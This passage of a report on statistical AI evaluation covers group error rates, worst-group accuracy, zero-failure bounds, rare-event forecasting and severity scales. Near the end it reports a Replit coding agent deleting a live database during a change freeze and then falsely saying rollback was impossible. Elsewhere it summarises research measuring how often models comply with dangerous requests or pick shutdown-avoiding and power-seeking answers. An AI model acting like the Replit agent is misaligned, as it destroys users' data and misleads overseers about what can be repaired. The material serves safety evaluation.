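Like the robustness score for agents, this ratio can favor the worse product. A product with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of two groups looks perfectly even, but its error rate for both groups is at least ten times that of a product with rates of 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 10,000 for the other. Biometric Update reports that NIST considered this problem when it chose its summary measures.

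A large ratio between two groups' error rates can matter even when both rates are tiny, though vendors sometimes argue that it hardly does. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and stresses that both rates are very low. Such rates may be acceptable for unlocking a phone. But if a shop's cameras compare each customer with 1,000 people on a watch list, and the comparisons are independent, a rate of 0.1% gives a customer a 63% chance of a false alarm, compared with 10% at a rate of 0.01%.

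Even the group rates may not apply to the buyer's own database. NIST warns that false alarms depend partly on how many people from each group are in the database, because each person is another chance of a wrong match. In NIST's test database, the largest group has nearly nine times as many people as the smallest. The results are useful for comparing algorithms on that database, but a shop or police force has to measure its own false alarm rate.

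### Rankings at a new hospital

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a buyer who can't test every product can choose the one with the best average and expect it to do best everywhere. The MIT researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality. They then tested the models on 71,433 images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data.

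Models that did better on the original collections generally did better at the new hospital too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.85, on a scale from −1 (one score falls as the other rises) to 1 (the scores rise together perfectly). The researchers then searched for images on which the pattern reversed. Their program, OODSelect, gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation as low as possible for a chosen number of images.

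| Images from the new hospital | Correlation, images chosen by the search | Correlation, images chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (14%) | −0.99 | 0.84 |
| 30,000 (42%) | −0.99 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 (70%) | −0.83 | 0.85 |
| 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 (84%) | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A search this flexible could find a reversal that applied only to the models it used, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and calculated these correlations with others. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two sets came from different model families. Small selections of the most often misclassified images mostly gave correlations close to zero, which suggests that the search was not simply picking the hardest images.

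They attribute this to shortcuts that models learn. For example, a model might associate a disease with a marking that one hospital puts on its X-rays. This would improve the model's score at that hospital but cause errors at a hospital that doesn't use the marking. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and those with an enlarged central chest cavity.

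Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, puts the result more strongly in MIT EECS's news article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. She says the model that performs best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The share varies by dataset, from drawings of objects at the low end to chest X-rays at the high end.

Her description fits the set of 30,000 X-rays well, because the ranking of models on them was almost exactly reversed. It fits the set of 55,000 less well, because a correlation of −0.46 means that better models tended to do worse, but the best model may not have been the worst. The correlation also describes the average over the chosen images, so the better models may have done no worse on many of them.

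The finding may not extend to general-purpose AI. The researchers also tested vision-language models, which handle both images and text, without training them for the task, and the correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. They don't take this as evidence that such models avoid the problem, because the models may have been trained on all of the datasets or none of them.

A hospital should therefore test the shortlisted products on its own patients and compare the results for each patient group. Lab Manager reported that Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, gave similar advice after earlier work on bias in medical imaging. In that work, the researchers retrained models to treat groups more equally, but the gaps reappeared when they used the models at other hospitals.

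### Chance error in the lowest of many scores

The more groups an evaluator tests, the lower the lowest score will tend to be, even if the system is equally accurate for every group. Suppose a chain of 20 clinics tests a tool on 50 cases at each clinic, and the tool's true accuracy is 90% everywhere. Clinics will record five errors on average, but some will record more by chance. The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 81.5%.

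To calculate this, let F(m) be the chance that one clinic records at most m errors. If the clinics are independent, the chance that all 20 do is F(m)²⁰, so

expected errors in the worst clinic = Σ (1 − F(m)²⁰), added over m = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum is 9.3 errors out of 50, which gives the 81.5%. The table shows the average lowest score for other numbers of groups, where each group has a true accuracy of 90%.

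| Number of groups | 50 cases in each | 500 cases in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 86.5% |

A supplier that reports 100 small groups will therefore look worse than an equally good competitor that reports five. The usual confidence interval doesn't solve the problem, because its 95% applies to a group chosen in advance. The system has a 2.5% chance of making ten or more errors at a particular clinic, but a 39% chance of making that many at one or more of the 20 clinics. With ten errors, the clinic's 95% interval would run from 67% to 89%, which excludes the true accuracy of 90%.

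The simplest remedy is to test new cases. If the system got 41 of 50 cases right (82%) at the lowest-scoring clinic, the chain can test it on 400 new cases from that clinic. A result near 360 correct (90%) would suggest that the first score was mostly bad luck, while a result near 328 (82%) would confirm the weakness. The new estimate should exclude the first 50 cases, because the evaluator picked the clinic based on those results. Retesting the next few lowest-scoring clinics is also worthwhile, since the system's true accuracy may be lowest at one of them.

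If new cases are too expensive, the evaluator can widen the intervals to allow for the number of groups. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by that number. For 20 groups and an overall confidence of 95%, each group gets an interval at 99.75% confidence (1 − 0.05/20). The interval for the clinic with 41 correct answers grows from 69–90% to 61–93%. The chance that at least one of the 20 intervals misses its true value is at most about 5%, but the intervals may be too wide to show whether a clinic meets the requirement.

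Partial pooling instead pulls each group's estimate toward the overall mean, with a stronger pull on smaller groups:

pooled estimate = w × group's accuracy + (1 − w) × overall accuracy

w = V / (V + s²)

V is the variance of the groups' true accuracies, and s² is the variance that chance adds to one group's score. With 50 cases and an accuracy near 90%, s² is 0.9 × 0.1 / 50, or 0.0018. The evaluator estimates V by subtracting s² from the variance of the observed scores. If the observed variance is 0.0027, V is 0.0009 and w is one-third, so the estimate of the clinic's accuracy rises from the observed 82% to 87.3%. With 500 cases in each clinic and the same V, w would be 0.83 and the estimate would be 83.3%.

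Pooled estimates are more accurate on average across groups, but they can hide the group an assessor is looking for. If a small clinic's true accuracy is 70% and it scores 70%, the same formula raises its score to 83.3%. An assessor can use pooling to decide which clinics to investigate first, but should also see the unpooled scores and shouldn't pass a clinic on its pooled estimate alone.

### Ever finer groups and missing labels

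One objection to worst-group accuracy is that evaluators can always divide people into smaller groups. Two sexes, five age bands, six languages and four sites make 240 groups, and a test of 5,000 cases would average about 21 per group. In the extreme, every case is its own group, and any system that makes a single mistake has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Results for broad groups can hide important differences within them. Grother reports that face recognition generally works better on men than on women, but that the order reverses for teenagers. When one algorithm searched for people whose stored photographs were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. An assessor who had only the results by sex would have expected it to miss more of the women.

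The assessor can use the requirement to decide when to stop dividing the results into smaller groups. If the hospital has promised equal service on every ward and to patients of every language, it needs results for each ward and each language. It needs results for combinations of ward and language only if it has reason to expect trouble there, such as on a ward that relies on translated letters. If some groups are still too small, the hospital can collect more cases or combine similar groups, and should report which ones it combined. NIST, for example, merges several countries into each region to get enough photographs.

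Measuring how a system performs for a group is harder when nobody has recorded who belongs to it. NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead and selects countries with little recent migration from other continents. A hospital that doesn't record patients' first languages could ask a sample of patients. AI systems can still treat groups unequally when records omit this information, since they can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not been able to see.

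Even without labels, the overall score sets a limit on how badly a group can do:

lowest possible accuracy in a group = 1 − (overall failure rate / group's share of cases)

If the result is negative, the lower limit is zero. At 92% overall accuracy, a group that makes up 40% of cases must have at least 80% accuracy, and one that makes up 20% must have at least 60%. A group that makes up 8% or less could get a wrong answer every time. The formula applies only to the cases tested, so conclusions about future cases are still subject to chance error.

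### What a search for weak groups can find

Programs such as Slice Finder and DivExplorer can find weak groups that nobody listed by searching combinations of recorded features for unusually poor results. They might show that a summarizing tool does badly on scanned letters for patients admitted at night, even though it does adequately on scanned letters and night admissions in general. They can't find a group defined by something missing from the records. They may also examine thousands of combinations, so the worst one will look bad partly by chance. The evaluator therefore has to confirm it on fresh cases.

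OODSelect works without recorded features, but it needs the correct answer for every case and results from many models. Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models for one dataset. A hospital comparing three products couldn't use the method in that form, although the researchers have published the images they selected from standard datasets. Because the program looks for cases where better models do worse, it can also miss a group that every model handles equally badly.

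The groups it finds can be hard to describe. For the X-rays, medical records helped the researchers identify conditions that were more common among the selected images. For several other datasets, they asked AI models what the selected images had in common, and the descriptions were unreliable. In one dataset, the new images were all sketches of objects and animals, but the suggested descriptions included "extreme weather conditions". A supplier can still use an unexplained group to test its next version, but a hospital can't send such cases to a radiologist until someone finds a way to recognize them before the model answers.

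## Rare failures and how many tests support a bound

A test of ordinary size can easily miss a rare failure. A summarizing tool that omits an allergy from 1 summary in 1,000 has a 61% chance of producing no omissions in a 500-summary test. The hospital therefore can't treat a clean result as proof that the tool meets its limit. It needs to know how high the failure rate could still be, and how many more tests it would take to determine whether that rate is within the limit.

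### Confidence intervals and worst cases

Readers can mistake the lower end of a confidence interval for a worst-case figure. Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 test items correctly. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. The lower figure is a cautious estimate of the system's average accuracy. Its accuracy on one ward could still be 60%.

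The calculation uses only the accuracy and the number of items. It gives the same margin whether the 50 failures are misspelled ward names or omitted allergies, and whether they come from every ward or just one.

Evaluators often don't make clear which average the interval describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the possible questions from which the test is a sample. An assessor usually wants generalized accuracy, because customers will ask questions that aren't in the test.

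The two need different intervals because results vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others (between-question variance, B), and a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next (within-question variance, W). With N questions and r runs of each,

variance of estimated benchmark accuracy = W / (N × r)

variance of estimated generalized accuracy = B / N + W / (N × r)

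Suppose the invoice company from the first section runs 200 invoices ten times each through its two systems, both 90% accurate. All of the fixed-failure system's variance is between invoices, so the company knows that system's accuracy on those 200 exactly, but its estimate for invoices in general has a margin of error of about 4.2 points. All of the random-failure system's variance is within invoices, so the margin is about 1.3 points both for those 200 and for invoices in general. Extra runs reduce only the variance within questions, so an evaluator needs more questions to reduce the rest.

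Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The researchers estimated the two parts of the variance with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

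According to NIST's *New Report*, an announcement summarizing the work, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On word problems about small tables of data, the models answered each question more consistently, and accuracy differed more between questions. On judging whether logical arguments are valid, results varied more from run to run. A buyer therefore has a better chance of identifying failures in advance on the word problems.

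### The bound after a test with no failures

To bound a rare failure, the evaluator asks how high the failure rate could be without making the test result implausible. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

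The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Solving the first line for n gives the number of failure-free tests needed to support a given limit.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free tests needed, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
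| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The hospital needs 2,995 summaries without an omission. The tool could write them in an afternoon, but somebody has to compare each one with the patient's record, which takes about 250 hours at five minutes each. If the hospital tightened the limit to 1 in 10,000 so that it could use the tool without reviewers, it would need ten times as many summaries.

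The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't help when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved that the tool never fails.

A 95% bound means that a tool whose true rate is above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of producing a result this clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this tool meets the limit. A good tool can also fail the test. A tool that omits an allergy from 1 summary in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 summaries without an omission. Even a tool with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail about a quarter of the time. A supplier that agrees to a zero-failure test therefore needs a product far better than the requirement to be likely to pass.

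### The exact bound when some failures occur

If the test finds k failures, the evaluator looks for the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who proposed it:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, added over i = 0, 1, …, k

Each term is the chance of exactly i failures in n tests. When k = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the earlier equation. A spreadsheet can solve the equation for any k < n using the inverse of the beta distribution, with probability 0.95 and parameters k + 1 and n − k.

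| Failures found | Upper bound after 3,000 tests | Tests needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 0.26% | about 7,750 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,510 |

Three failures in 3,000 tests is an observed rate of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could be more than two and a half times as high. A larger test that permits a few failures is fairer to a good supplier. The tool that fails on 1 summary in 2,000 has a 57% chance of passing a test that permits five failures in 10,510 summaries, and a 22% chance of passing the zero-failure test.

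The assessor should check whether the supplier calculated a one-sided bound, as here, or a two-sided 95% interval. The two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit after a test with no failures is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

The hospital and the supplier also have to agree on the number of tests and permitted failures before testing starts, because a supplier that starts again after every failure will eventually complete a run without one. A tool that fails at exactly the permitted rate has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 summaries without an omission, and a 51% chance of doing so at least once in 14 attempts.

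### When 3,000 tests are worth fewer

The formulas assume independent tests. Suppose a supplier takes 100 patient records, writes 30 requests for each, and reports 3,000 summaries without an omission. If the tool's success depends entirely on the record, the supplier has really run 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. A common adjustment for partly related tests is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

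where m is the number of tests in each related set and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With sets of 30 and a ρ of only 0.1, the 3,000 summaries are worth about 770, for a bound near 0.4%. A test without failures gives the evaluator no way to estimate ρ, so using 3,000 different records is safer than adjusting afterwards.

Grading errors weaken the evidence too. If the grader notices only 90% of omissions, a test in which it finds none shows only that noticed omissions are rare. The hospital would then need about 3,330 summaries with no omissions found to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. It would also have to plant omissions in some summaries to find out what the grader misses.

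The bound applies only to the population from which the evaluator drew the tests. If 15% of the hospital's patients have a recorded drug allergy, as before, the test with no failures supports a bound of only about 1 in 150 for an allergy clinic where every patient has one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software receives in use. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result between environments.

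### How low a failure rate testing can support

A stricter limit requires proportionally more tests, so direct testing eventually becomes impossible. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing flight software would need. They considered a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing.

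| Copies running at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One observed failure would still give only a crude estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating with a reliability growth model, which predicts the failure rate after future bug fixes from the rates measured after earlier ones. In one experimental program, removing bugs lowered the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

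Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If the software handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many AI products are closer to this exception than to a flight control system, because an evaluator can run thousands of requests in parallel. But they also noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, as it does for the hospital. The supply of real cases is also limited. A limit of 1 failure in a million requires three million summaries, more than the hospital produces in 12 years.

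Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating how confident an observer should be after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing,

chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is only 50%. For the chance of a million more failure-free hours to reach 50%, an observer would first have to see the system run for a million hours without failing.

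The records of a military-style command and control system show the same diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

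According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organization RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. At the time, crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, and reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths. The table gives the test mileage needed to answer three questions about each.

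| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it really is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

For the last row, Kalra and Paddock required an 80% chance that the test would detect the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the miles in the first figure on deaths and about 500 years to cover those in the last. They concluded that developers could not show by test driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release. They called for simulation, pilot programs and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates,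 and they expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

### What earlier evidence can add

An observer seldom starts with no knowledge. The supplier may have a good record, or the product may resemble one that has worked for years. Littlewood and Strigini include such evidence through Bayesian statistics, in which an observer states a prior belief and updates it with the test results. The chance of t more hours without failure becomes

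((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe the prior belief. If a is 1, the belief has the same effect as b extra hours of failure-free running. Suppose an assessor wants an even chance of a million more hours without failure and can test for only 1,000. Then b must be 999,000. Nearly all of the confidence would come from the prior belief, and the test would hardly matter.

A supplier's record rarely justifies a belief that strong. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that chance is 90%. This estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The assumption is at least as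 doubtful for an AI product whose supplier has replaced the underlying model.

A mathematical proof can also reduce testing. If a supplier proves that the software always blocks unauthorized payments, an assessor can drop those payments from the test, as long as the proof's formal description of the software matches how the product is set up.

### Accelerated testing

Evaluators can also look for failures where they are most likely. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate a test of an AI system: run more tasks in a given time, feed it more difficult or corrupted inputs, or make its surroundings worse, for example by causing tool faults. The last two produce more failures than ordinary use would, so the evaluator has to convert the result back:

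overall failure rate = Σ (share of real work × failure rate), added over each class of case

Suppose 2% of the hospital's records contain a handwritten allergy note. The hospital tests 300 of these records and finds 6 omissions, a rate of 2%. At that rate, these records alone would account for about 4 omissions in 10,000 summaries, or 40% of the permitted number. The hospital would have needed to sample about 15,000 records at random to get 300 with handwritten notes.

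The other 98% of records still need a separate test, because an evaluator may be wrong about which cases are difficult. NIST reports that question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. Accelerated testing is therefore better at finding rare failures than at showing that there are none.

Newer methods apply the same idea to the randomness in a language model's answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces many harmful ones, and weight each answer by how likely the real model is to produce it relative to the unsafe one. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times as likely to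 produce an answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Another approach divides a rare event into steps. If 1 answer in 100 reaches a first warning level, 1 in 100 of those reaches a second, and 1 in 100 of those is harmful, the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in a million, although no step is rarer than 1 in 100. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and proposes a way to score such estimates. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues instead sample more from partly written answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event. They choose these answers using signals from inside the model, so an outside assessor would need the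 supplier's cooperation.

### Data from actual use

Driverless taxis have now covered a distance that seemed out of reach when RAND published its report. Waymo, which operates them in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That works out to about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With 3 crashes, the upper confidence bound is about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

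There is much less evidence on deaths alone. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The comparison would also be rough, since Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways.

The results apply to the roads where the cars drove, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit of the data. Waymo's comparison is also imperfect because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not in its figures for serious injuries, where a correction would probably make human drivers look worse.

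Failures in the field may also cluster, which makes a trend look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this, the researchers couldn't distinguish the decline from no change.

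Field data arrive only after the public has been exposed to the risk. A hospital can reduce that exposure by having staff check every summary during the first months and record each omission. At 20,000 summaries a month, it would collect the 2,995 checked summaries it needs in less than a week, if staff could check them that fast.

### Forecasting failures beyond the test set

A developer may want to know what will happen over a million requests after testing only a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, makes such forecasts with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. The method estimates the chance that the model will comply with each request, which is more informative than a pass or a fail because a model that refuses a dangerous request may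 still comply once in 1,000 tries. The highest chances among the tested requests indicate how high the chance will be for the worst request in a larger set.

The method has five steps.

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. The researchers call this the elicitation probability. An evaluator can sample many answers and count, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly if the model's token probabilities are available.
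2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, record the share of all test requests that scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000 requests, the share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b. For many distributions, the extreme upper end follows such a line approximately.
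5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in use. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests the highest probability is 1% and the tenth-highest is 0.1%, and the fitted line passes through both. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies −ln p by two-thirds.

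| Requests | Probability for the worst request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

The request most likely to cause a failure accounts for only part of the risk. If each of n requests gets one answer, and request i has probability pᵢ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With 100,000 requests that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single request was likely to cause a failure.

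The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 generated requests for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by a factor of about 250. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

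Across all the settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. An assessor who relied on this method would still have underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% of the time with the simpler method.

The method did better on a less extreme problem. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points for questions where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the ones where a developer would need a forecast.

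Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one specific sentence, because this takes little computation. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. An outside assessor could use this version without access to the model's internals, but would have to sample and grade at least 100 answers to each request.

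The forecasts assume that requests in deployment come from the same population as those in the test. An attacker who changes tactics after seeing the model's answers breaks that assumption. Because the line depends on only ten scores, an unusual test set can change its slope considerably, and a small test set may contain nothing from the extreme end of the distribution. The researchers checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of requests relies on the line staying straight far beyond the range they checked.

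*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the population of prompts. A supplier's forecast based on its own prompts may therefore be far from the rate at the hospital.

Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made. Until forecasts include them, a low forecast can't meet a requirement for 95% confidence, though a high one is still a good reason to delay a purchase and run more tests.

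## Severity and how to weigh the worst failures

Accuracy scoring gives every failure a 0, however much harm it does. An agent loses one point for deleting a company's database, the same as for writing a date in the wrong format.

The second kind of failure happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, while he was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced safeguards, including automatic separation of live and development databases.

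The severity of this failure depends partly on whether anyone could undo it. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes "permanent data loss", which contradicts Fortune's report. Graders should therefore check such facts themselves rather than rely on a summary or the agent's own account.

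### Building a severity scale

A severity scale is a short list of levels, each defined clearly enough that two people would put the same failure at the same level. The definitions need to use criteria a grader can check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) uses four criteria: how far the harm could spread, whether it is reversible, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the problem before it did harm. Its ratings of particular failures are illustrations, not validated scores.

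Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, built a severity scale for agents under attack. Each run gets the level of the worst action the agent completed, and chains of actions have a separate top level.

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful |
| 1 | The agent tried a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| 2 | A completed action affected only the user and is reversible |
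| 3 | A completed action affected only the user and is irreversible |
| 4 | The effect reached another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | The action gave someone new access or powers |
| 6 | The agent completed a chain of harmful actions that grew more severe |

The scale accounts for reversibility only when the harm is limited to the user, so a calendar invitation sent to an outsider and the permanent loss of a shared database would both be level 4. A buyer who mainly fears losing data should split that level.

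Medicine already has definitions of how severe a harm is. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses five classes from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Severe harm includes symptoms that require life-saving treatment and are associated with a shortened life or major long-term harm.

The hospital also has to decide whether to grade the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred. An omitted penicillin allergy hurts nobody if the doctor happens to prescribe something else, and in a test there is no patient to hurt. Grading potential harm keeps luck out of the rating, as long as the hospital states its assumptions, for example that staff rely on the summary without checking the record.

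Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded potential harm in 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Before scoring any system, physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm of taking a bad one or omitting a good one. Across 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools, the share of cases with potentially severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. If the hospital's scale covered only what the tool writes, graders would miss omissions, which worry the hospital most.

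### Checking that graders agree

Two graders can agree on most failures and still disagree about most of the severe ones. Suppose they rate 200 failures and each calls 10 severe, but only 3 failures are on both lists. The graders agree on 186 of the 200, or 93%, but only because most failures are obviously minor.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

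Each grader calls 95% of failures minor and 5% severe, so they would agree on about 90.5% by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). They actually agree on 93%, which gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

When graders rate severity on a scale with several levels, confusing mild with severe is a worse error than confusing moderate with severe. Weighted kappa accounts for this difference when the same two graders rate everything, and Krippendorff's alpha does so for larger panels. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for scoring risks and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system can be deployed. These thresholds are partly a matter of convention. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement that could be compared with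 them. He picked the papers to cover different kinds of mistake, so the share across the field may differ.

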